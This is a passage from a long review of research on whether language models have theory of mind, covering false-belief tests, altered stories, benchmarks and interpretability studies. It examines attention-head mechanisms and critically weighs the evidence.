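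The human volunteers in Strachan and colleagues' study also failed on half of the alterations they saw, and nobody concludes that they lack theory of mind. But this comparison supports the case for the models only if people fail the same items about as often, and a score of 0% on the transparent containers would be surprising in human adults.

### Altered stories in 2026

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tests, but warned that a pass would mean less because the models would have trained on his paper. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories based on seven of his alterations, with two questions for each. The four models that reason before answering got full marks on 26 of 32 answers about misleading labels, including 7 of 8 about the transparent container. All four passed when someone told the character that the object had moved.

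The models failed almost completely on the other two changes to the moved-object story. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while Adu is at school, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where it is in plain view when Adu returns. Claude labelled this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Every model got both questions of this kind wrong. When the containers were transparent, only GPT-5 earned any marks, and it got half.

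De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of visual imagination, because the change seems trivial only to someone who pictures the room. Claude's remark fits the template explanation at least as well, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The right answer is also debatable, since Adu might walk towards the chest before he notices the flower. De Haan and colleagues asked only two questions per change, which is very few. They also tested only models, so we don't know how many people would give the same answer.

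Reasoning in writing seems to help models avoid answering from the familiar template. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and argued that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. With reasoning switched on, it answered toys the first time. But Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues found in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (2026) that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on altered tasks overall but lowered it for some kinds of alteration. Every model they tested did much worse on altered tasks than on the originals. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) cites two more studies from the same year, by Rocca and colleagues and by Rooy, that found inconsistent answers to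 slightly modified stories.

Models made the opposite mistake on a recent benchmark, Chan, Chung and colleagues' *MuSeToM* (2026). In it, a character starts with a belief and then notices something that may or may not be a good reason to change it. Noor, for instance, thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. If the foam tastes of almonds, she should change her mind, but a carton of almond milk nearby is not enough. Models often treated clues like the carton as sufficient. The best of the 18 models was right 86% of the time about whether the character should change her mind, compared with 94% for three graduate students. On questions about what she would then believe, the best model scored 75% and the students again scored 94%.

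A model following the Sally-Anne template should leave characters with their old beliefs, but these models updated the characters' beliefs too readily. That looks more like reliance on whatever stands out in the text. The benchmark itself may contain surface cues, because Chan and colleagues found that the wording of the clues still predicted the answers better than chance without the rest of the story. The 18 models included none from the Claude or Gemini families.

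Memorisation can no longer explain much of the models' performance, since they pass many stories that researchers wrote specifically to test them. Nor can a fixed rule that the character is always wrong, because the newer models pass most of the altered-label stories. The surface-cue objection still has some force because the models' success depends on how a story is built. A model that passes the standard test may fail a version that differs by one preposition, and nobody can yet predict which changes will cause this. A pass on a standard story is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on an unfamiliar one.

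Ullman also objects that a model might pass every alteration anyone has thought of because it has seen enough examples to cover the gaps between them, and no score could answer this objection. He thinks it is consistent to trust the test for children and doubt it for such a model, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recorded voice that does the same. A model's internal workings are therefore relevant evidence, and some of that evidence counts against simple memorisation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that part of the computation models use for the task also appears in tasks with no characters.

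## The case that a pass shows too little: using beliefs to predict and act

Suppose a language model passes a false-belief test without relying on surface cues. Some researchers think this would still show very little, because answering one question about Sally is a small part of what people do with a theory of mind. People also use what Sally believes to predict what she will do next, to judge whether she was careless, and to decide whether to tell her where the marble is. A person who can answer the question will normally use the answer in these ways too, but a language model might not.

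### An old complaint about the children's test

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argue that children need more than theory of mind to pass. A child has to follow what two characters do, remember where the object was as well as where it is, and understand that the experimenter wants to know where Sally will look, not where she should look. Simpler versions let children pass six months to a year earlier. But no version can remove the main difficulty. People's beliefs are usually true, so the child has to set aside a rule of thumb that nearly always works.

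Three-year-olds also fail tests that have a similar structure but don't involve beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes it, and asks what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box behind a screen. The experimenter then puts a second marble in an identical box in front of the screen, moves that marble to a basket, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Older autistic children pass both tests but fail the false-belief test, which suggests that they have a specific difficulty with belief. Three-year-olds fail all three, so their false-belief score doesn't show what they find hard.

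Bloom and German also argue that theory of mind involves much more than passing this test. They describe a 1996 study by O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When the children later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent when it was put there. These children were far too young to pass the Sally-Anne test, but they adjusted their requests to what their parents knew.

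Bloom and German say that failing the false-belief test may be uninformative but passing it isn't, and that a chimpanzee passing would be "big news". That makes sense for a subject that has to overcome the test's difficulties. A language model has the whole story in front of it and can easily keep track of one marble, so it overcomes much less by passing. Bloom and German's point that theory of mind includes more than the test measures applies to models as well as to children.

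### The same answers or the same method

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman point out that researchers can mean several things when they credit a model with theory of mind. They may mean only that it gives the same answers as people, or also that it reaches those answers by the same computations. Or they may mean that these computations amount to a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the model can also use to infer what someone believes from what she does. Both sides of the debate over language models could be right, because most of the evidence for theory of mind concerns the models' answers and most of the evidence against it concerns their computations.

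Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that tests should assess the computations that produce a response. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a mark on its forehead touches the mark after seeing its reflection. This wouldn't mean that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also recommend testing open models, which don't change after release, because companies can keep training a model on the items it has failed.

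This standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about which computations people use. People may apply a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A researcher can't check whether a model matches a method that nobody has identified. Requiring the human method is also open to Millière and Rathkopf's charge of chauvinism.

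### Does GPT-4o have a theory at all?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid this problem by asking whether a model has any theory of how minds work, even one unlike the human theory. Such a theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, so that it gives matching answers in situations that differ only on the surface. It should also be consistent, so that the beliefs it infers from an action also predict that action.

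In tests run in November 2024, GPT-4o had to say which of two containers a character called Jason would open. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he may like both fruits or only one. These possibilities make 243 cases. A second set of 243 cases had the same logical structure but was about a film festival, with one film starting in five minutes and another in ninety. Each film could be action, romance or both.

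Muchovej and colleagues compared the answers with those of simple rule-based programs. The most human-like program considers beliefs, desires and effort, so it predicts that Jason will go to the basket only when he thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't.

| What the program takes into account | GPT-4o's agreement, containers | GPT-4o's agreement, films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87% | 60% |
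| Desires and costs | 66% | 49% |
| Costs only (always the box or the earlier film) | 74% | 45% |

Always answering "box" would score 85%, almost as high as GPT-4o's 87%, because the human-like program chooses the box 85% of the time. But GPT-4o did not always answer "box", and we can work out from the percentages where it differed from the program. The program chose the basket in 36 cases. GPT-4o chose it in 34 of those and in 29 others. With the films, GPT-4o chose the later one in all 36 of the corresponding cases and in 97 others.

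GPT-4o therefore nearly always chose the more costly option when Jason had a good reason to take it. It also tended to choose that option when he didn't, especially at the festival. This looks more like a problem with weighing costs than with tracking beliefs. It may not be a mistake, since some people would rather wait for a film they are sure to like than rush to one that is half romance. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules, not people, so their results can't show whether it is.

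If GPT-4o were applying one theory, its answers about the containers should closely predict its answers about the films. The correlation was 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.78 when it inferred beliefs from actions, and only 0.18 when it inferred desires. To test consistency, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the mental states it had inferred. It did in 56% to 78% of container cases, depending on what it had to infer, and in 81% to 89% of film cases.

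Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no unified theory of mind. The low correlations make that a fair conclusion, though GPT-4o came closest to having one when dealing with belief. They tested only one model, so their expectation that others would do similarly is a guess. They also point out that nobody has asked whether the social abilities of other primates are coherent, abstract and consistent, so apes might fail by this standard too.

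### Predicting an opponent and beating it

A model might predict correctly what someone will do and then ignore its own prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind. They count stating what someone believes or wants as part of it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other person. They measure it by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible player would have done against the same opponent:

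regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − reward received)

Their simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against a program that makes the same move a hundred times in a row. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and averages 1 per round. A random player averages 0, so its regret, the shortfall from the best player's score, is 1 per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the program's moves, and calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

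| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 correctly predicted its opponent's moves almost every time but played no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 won despite predicting its opponent's moves badly. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor playing well guarantees the other, and that the usual benchmarks are broken because they measure only prediction.

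The table supports the first part of that conclusion, but it is less clear that the experiment tests theory of mind. Predicting that a program that has played rock fifty times will play rock again requires no thought about beliefs. When the researchers told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the opponent's behavior from scratch. LLaMA-3 no longer had to predict the opponent's move in that test, so its problem was choosing a good reply. These models are also old, and GPT-5 adjusted well to much subtler opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games.

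### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same gap using 1,147 two-sentence stories about what people know. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

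| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% are worse than guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she had known about the mould, even though it had said she didn't know. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because it started from the fact that there was a snake and worked out what a sensible person would do about one.

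The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because there is no true-belief control. In every story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, got 91.8% on that question and 22.1% on what the character would do. It seems more likely that the model tends to say "no" than that it understands what people know but can't use that understanding. The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of understanding. The low scores in the other columns are still failures. When Gu and colleagues reworded the question about reasonableness for three models, none scored above 30%.

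### Are language models smarter than chimpanzees?

In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. They adapted 500 stories from websites where people post fiction, shortening them to about 93 words each. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops deep in the bushes beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls, but Rufus doesn't bring the stick back. The model has to say whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911.

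People chose the right action 92% of the time. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and GPT-5.4 61%, while GPT-4o was at chance. GPT-5 scored only 58%, although it had helped to write the questions, and letting it reason for longer made almost no difference. The human figure comes from just two undergraduates, who can't represent people in general. They answered 50 questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, but even 81% is well above the best model's score.

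The title is based on a mistake. Yang and colleagues say that chimpanzees can't work out what others know, and they cite a 2008 review by Call and Tomasello. But that review concluded that chimpanzees do understand what others see and know, though not that others can have false beliefs. Kaminski and colleagues found the same in their cup game. Mark has no belief about the injured person, so his story tests whether a reader can recognize ignorance, an ability that chimpanzees seem to share with humans. We can't answer the title's question from the scores either, because chimpanzees can't read the stories.

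The models did much better with a hint. When Yang and colleagues told them to pay attention to what each character knows, their accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best score was 85%. Gu and colleagues found something similar when they reminded models of the answer they had given about what Mary knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting what she would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on judging whether that behavior was reasonable rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o also improved, but still scored only 42.2% on judging the behavior. Telling models to think step by step helped much less.

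A hint might work just by making models assume that everyone is ignorant, which is the right assumption in both sets of stories. A second test by Yang and colleagues makes this less likely. They gave models 500 sound stories and 500 with a plot hole, in which a character acts on something he couldn't have known. A model that simply called more stories flawed would do better on the flawed ones and worse on the sound ones. The same hint raised overall accuracy by 12.6 points, so it must have improved the models' judgement of who knew what. The best model scored 68% without the hint, and people scored 76%.

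### Creating a false belief

In all these tests except rock-paper-scissors, the model only has to answer questions. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, instead had GPT-4o-mini choose actions for characters in 200 simulated conversations. In one, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" They varied whether the speaker and the listener knew that the handle was broken. If only the listener knows, he should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. When both know about the handle, the listener is supposed to treat the request as a literal question about whether the window can still be opened.

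Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test so that the model had to create Sally's false belief. The model received a list of goals, such as making one person believe an object is in one room when it is in another. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't tell anyone anything. Some goals involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs. For each of the 600 tasks, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story with questions about the same beliefs.

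These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved all the goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The last three models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. They could say what the characters believed but were much worse at getting the characters to hold those beliefs. GPT-5 did equally well at both, and beat the 40 human volunteers at achieving the goals. But its answers to the questions hardly predicted its success at the matching tasks, since it achieved the goals in 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly and in 73% of the others. A question-and-answer score is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will act, even when the two averages are the same.

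GPT-5's result is good evidence against the view that language models can only talk about beliefs. But the characters in these tasks always did as they were told and believed whatever they had last seen, so a model could succeed with a simple rule about who saw what. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may depend more on associations between words.

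GPT-5 did badly at predicting what Mary would do but well at giving characters false beliefs. One likely reason is that Slater and colleagues' instructions stated the goals in terms of what people believe, while the stories about Mary and Mark never mention belief. The effect of the hints fits this explanation. Recent models may have more trouble noticing that somebody's belief matters than using the belief once they have identified it.

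### What an unused ability is worth

Apes, by contrast, can act on what others know without stating it. A chimpanzee in the cup game more often takes the piece of food that its rival hasn't seen. The apes in the helping test unlocked a box, and the bonobos pointed. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, these apes showed some functional theory of mind, which LLaMA-2 did not. The King Kong films suggest that apes also have some literal theory of mind, which covers any prediction of what others will do, even an unspoken one. Researchers don't take apes' inability to talk about others' minds as evidence that they know nothing about them, and the same reasoning should apply to O'Neill's two-year-olds.

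Defenders of language models can reverse this reasoning. If failing to state a belief doesn't prove that an ape has no grasp of it, failing to act on a belief doesn't prove this of a model. This is Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance again. Hu, Sosa and Ullman are sceptical about many of the passes, but they accept that a model can also be wrong for the wrong reasons. The hints support this defence, particularly the one in which Yang and colleagues told models what to think about but not what any character knew, because a model with no grasp of knowledge and ignorance could not have used it.

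But an ability that appears only after a hint is limited. Nobody told the chimpanzees to consider what their rivals had seen. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that has read about a banned growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete called Matt, eats there regularly. If the assistant assumes he has heard the news too, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him. In practice nobody would ask the assistant whether Matt knew, though it might well answer correctly if someone did.

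It is also unclear why models fail these tests without a hint. A model that predicts Mary will report the mould may not have registered that she doesn't know about it, or may have registered this but failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would take evidence from inside the model.

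## What happens inside a language model when it answers a false-belief question

Researchers can read every number that an open language model computes while it processes a story, and they can change any of those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Psychologists cannot do this with a child or an ape. If a model wrongly predicts that Mary will report the mould, researchers can check whether it encoded her ignorance but did not use that information. They can also check whether the steps behind a correct answer have anything to do with beliefs.

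### Reading and changing activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer adds something to each list, and the model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. Qwen2.5-14B, a model that features in several of the studies below, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in all. A head computes a "query" from the token it is working on and a "key" from each token so far, then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query:

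attention from token t to token s ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here q_t · k_s is larger when the query and key match better, and d is the number of entries in each. For example, at the end of "Sally will look for the marble in the", a head might match the earlier word "basket" and copy it to the current position.

Probing tests what information the activations contain. Researchers record the activations for many stories and use them to train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about each story, such as whether Sally saw the marble move. Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the model's answer. Researchers run the model on one story, then run it on a second story with some activations replaced by those from the same place in the first run, and check whether the answer to the second story changes.

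### What a barista believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B, a small model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Each story ended with a statement, for instance that the pitcher contains almond milk. Some probes were trained to predict whether the statement was true, and others whether Noor would think it was true.

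Probes on many of the attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. For some heads, a single probe could predict both answers at once, so Mistral's activations contained Noor's belief as well as the true state of the world.

But a probe is a separate program, so it can pick up information that the model never uses. Something like this seems to have happened in Mistral. When Zhu and colleagues asked it what the character believed and gave it two options, it was right in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories, which is worse than guessing. There it usually gave the real state of the world, even though some of its attention heads carried information about the belief. A model can therefore get a question about someone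 like Mary wrong even when it contains information about what she knows.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts stating that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. A probe applied to the activations at a colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality. The researchers then found the part of those activations that controls the answer and swapped it between prompts. The swap changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so that part did not distinguish belief from reality. The model selected between the two later, at the end of the question.

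Zhu and colleagues used a method called steering to test whether Mistral's belief information could affect its answers. They took the heads where probing had worked best and pushed their activations in the direction that meant "true for the character but not in reality". They did the same with another small model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Model | True-belief stories correct | False-belief stories correct | Both versions correct |
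|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing Mistral's activations in the chosen direction clearly improved its answers, while random directions made almost no difference. The chosen direction also raised Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do from 30% to 40%. DeepSeek's result is less impressive because it got more false-belief stories right but more true-belief stories wrong, and it got both stories in a pair right hardly more often. This would happen if steering had only made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

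### How a model looks up Bob's belief

Steering shows that some activations matter, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither container is transparent. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains. On their account, it does this as follows:

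1. It gives each character, container and drink a mark for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each marked as the first of their type, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they serve as an address. The marks for Carla and the cup go to "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their marks to the last token, where they serve as a pointer.
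4. Attention matches the pointer to the address at "beer" and brings back the beer's own mark, "first drink".
5. Attention then uses that mark to find the word "beer" and copies it to the last token, which gives the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the model is asked what Bob believes the cup contains, no address matches both Bob and the cup, so the model answers "unknown", as instructed. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a further lookback retrieves information about Carla, and the answer becomes "coffee". The researchers could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, but it is probably Carla's mark.

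The best evidence for these steps comes from a patching experiment in which the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories. Suppose the first story is the one above and the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activations already held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the activations held only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the first story is beer.

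A model that had memorised the Sally-Anne story would have no reason to work like this. The lookbacks also operated across stories with many different names, containers and drinks. But these stories hardly test false belief, because each character either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so nobody is mistaken. The instructions also state that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and much of the purpose of a false-belief test is to find out whether the subject knows this without being told. When the characters can't see each other, the model only has to find the drink that goes with Bob and the bottle. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same marks when Llama answered questions about true and false beliefs in the set of stories that includes Noor's, but they could not repeat all their experiments there.

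### The false-photograph control

If a model answers belief questions with a general method for keeping track of information, it should use the same steps for questions that have nothing to do with minds. Psychologists have a control for this, based on the photograph test that three-year-olds fail. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* recounts that Deborah Zaitchik designed the test for children and that researchers later adapted it for brain-scanning studies.

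*Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, describes two matched stories from Aichhorn and colleagues. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van heading for the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader must say where she will look for it. In the photo story, Julia photographs the van in front of a pond, the van moves to the market place, and the reader must say where it is in the picture. Both answers depend on an outdated representation of the van, but only the first depends on what someone thinks.

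*Re-imaging the intentional stance* describes a version in which people lie in a scanner and read 24 stories, half about beliefs and half about things like photographs. They have ten seconds for each story and then answer a true-or-false question. The researchers look for brain areas that are more active during the belief stories. *Taking common ground into account* reports several, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain and the medial prefrontal cortex, which Hayashi and colleagues silenced in macaques.

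The right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, has received the most attention. According to Sahin and colleagues, it responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same content in a photograph, map or sign. Its activity also varies with what a person believes, but not with whether the belief is true. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that humans have a system specifically for reasoning about minds, but Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta asked in 2011 whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. In *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013) found similar activity in 462 neurotypical adults and 31 autistic adults, so the response does not separate the groups the way the Sally-Anne test separated autistic children from others.

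### Photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues gave language models the photograph control and added another made of Python code, with no people or pictures in it. They wrote stories from three templates, about a food truck, dyed hair and a library book. These are the truck story and the code:

| Prompt | Representation out of date | Representation up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. She would look on Elm Avenue. | Alice sees Bob move the truck. She would look on Juniper Lane. |
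| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The picture shows Elm Avenue. | Someone photographs it afterwards. The picture shows Juniper Lane. |
| Python | The variable b is a copy of the list a. When an item in a changes, b keeps the old one. | The variable b is another name for the list a. When an item in a changes, so does b. |

Sahin and colleagues say that a representation has diverged from the world when it is out of date. To separate the heads that respond to divergence from those that retrieve the answer, they paired prompts that differed in either divergence or the answer, but not both. For example, in one prompt Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, while in the other she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue, but her belief is out of date only in the first. If a head's output in the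 second prompt encodes that her belief is up to date, patching that output into the first should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

They did this for every head in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, and scored each head by how far it moved the answer:

score = (log odds of predicted answer against original answer, after patching) − (the same log odds before patching)

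The heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores were weakly correlated (0.26). When a pair of prompts differed in both divergence and answer, the sum of the two sets of scores predicted the heads' scores on that pair almost perfectly (0.98). The model seems to compute whether the representation is out of date and then retrieve the old or the new location accordingly.

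The divergence heads were largely the same for all three kinds of prompt. The correlation between the heads' scores was 0.90 for belief and Python code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for belief and photographs. Only 49 of the 1,920 heads had a significant effect on divergence in the belief stories, so these correlations mostly reflect whether the same few dozen heads matter in each case. Oddly, belief was closer to code than to photographs, and with a correlation of 0.76, some heads may matter more for one than for the other.

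Heads can have matching scores without carrying the same signal, so Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of the heads that had affected divergence in the belief stories. They calculated how each head's output differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference to the head's output while the model answered a question about a belief. This moved the log odds towards the other location by 23.2, compared with 20.9 when they used the difference from the belief stories and 15.6 when they used the difference from code. All three figures are relative to the effect of steering the heads in a random direction. Subtracting the differences instead of adding them reversed the effect.

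The comparison between photographs and beliefs is impressive because the researchers calculated the belief-derived push from the same prompts they tested it on, which gave it an advantage. The signal transferred less well in other cases. On photograph questions, the belief-derived push had 68% of the effect of the photograph-derived push, and the code-derived push had 23%. On code questions, the belief-derived and photograph-derived pushes each had less than 40% of the effect of the code-derived push.

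Even an effect of 23.2 logits, which multiplies the odds by about ten billion, can leave the model's answer unchanged if the model starts out more confident than that. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted a false-belief signal from the activations before layer 42. The retrieval heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, and the log odds moved by 13.5 logits on average. But the model still answered 94% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 97% before. Adding the signal to true-belief stories reduced accuracy more, from 93% to 64%.

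The heads might also be responding to a surface cue. In the stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first, so a head that seems to detect divergence might just be detecting the first place mentioned. Sahin and colleagues separated these explanations using code, where they could vary the item's position without changing whether the list was a copy. The divergence heads' outputs matched copying much more closely than position. In a second experiment, with more complicated programs, they matched position more closely. But when the researchers made the answer's position identical in both prompts, patching these heads still changed the model's preference by nearly as much as before. This is good evidence against the simple cue in code, but the researchers didn't run the same test on the stories.

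The main patching results were replicated in Gemma-2-27B, a model from another company. Its divergence heads for beliefs overlapped with those for photographs, and its retrieval heads were in later layers. The steering results come only from Qwen.

### Is a general mechanism still theory of mind?

These results count against the idea that Qwen has a dedicated faculty for reasoning about minds. The heads that matter when Alice's belief is out of date also matter when a Python list is out of date, and reading a list requires no insight into anyone's mind. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar in three other small models. The part of the activations that controlled answers about hypothetical situations also controlled answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. These models distinguished the actual situation from other contexts, but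 they did not handle beliefs separately from the others.

That study's prompts stated each belief outright, so it did not test whether the models could infer what someone believes. In their other paper, Steele and colleagues found that models of this size did not reliably infer a character's belief from what the character had seen, while models about twice as large did. So a larger model might have something specific to belief in the earlier steps, where it infers what the character thinks.

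The contrast with the human brain is also indirect, because the brain and model studies mostly looked for different things. Scanner studies subtract activity during photograph stories from activity during belief stories, which removes whatever the two have in common. Humans may also have a general divergence detector that this method would not show. Sahin and colleagues mostly looked for heads that the tasks share. A fair comparison would require searching a model for heads that matter for beliefs but not for photographs, which Sahin and colleagues accept may exist.

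On the other hand, a general mechanism is more than a memorised template. If a model had only learned that "the person who comes back is wrong", we would not expect it to use the same attention heads for copied lists, and a signal taken from photographs should not change its answers about Alice. A template that covered all three tasks would have to be abstract enough to amount to a rule about outdated representations. In these stories, a false belief is an outdated representation, so detecting one is part of the test. Millière and Rathkopf would add that a method can be general and flexible without being the one humans use.

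Evidence of a general mechanism is compatible with the failures on altered stories, because the mechanism can still receive bad input. The divergence heads need a signal that Alice's belief is out of date, and these experiments don't show how the model produces that signal. In the truck story, the text says that she can no longer see the truck. A model that relied on cues like "she left" could have the same divergence and retrieval heads and still be wrong about the flower in plain view on Adu's suitcase. Sahin and colleagues have not tested these heads on the varied stories that Sclar's program generates.

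This resembles submentalizing, Heyes's explanation of how apes might pass false-belief tests using general attention and memory. Qwen still used much of the same mechanism when the stories had no people in them. The retrieval heads fit her account best, since they were also active when a story contained no belief or photograph and the question was just where the truck was.

The divergence heads fit the memory-cue explanation less well. A green shirt could remind an ape of an earlier scene whether or not anyone in the film had a mistaken belief. The divergence heads respond to the relation between a representation and the world, which is closer to the concept that the false-belief test was meant to measure. But they don't seem to mark the representation as Alice's. A signal that meant only "out of date" would not be enough if Alice and Bob had left at different times and each remembered the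 truck in a different place. The model would also need to track who held which belief, which the marks for Bob and Carla could do. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together, with the divergence signal selecting the old or new version and a lookback fetching it. Stories with several characters and at least three locations would test this.

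## Which controls from ape research carry over to text

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the attention heads of the strongest commercial models, so they have to judge these models by their answers, much as psychologists judge apes by where they look and what they choose. Some psychologists therefore want AI researchers to borrow from animal research, though more its methods than its tests, since the King Kong films are of little use for testing a model that only takes text. This means asking what else could have produced an answer, then building a version of the test to find out.

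### Attributing too much and too little

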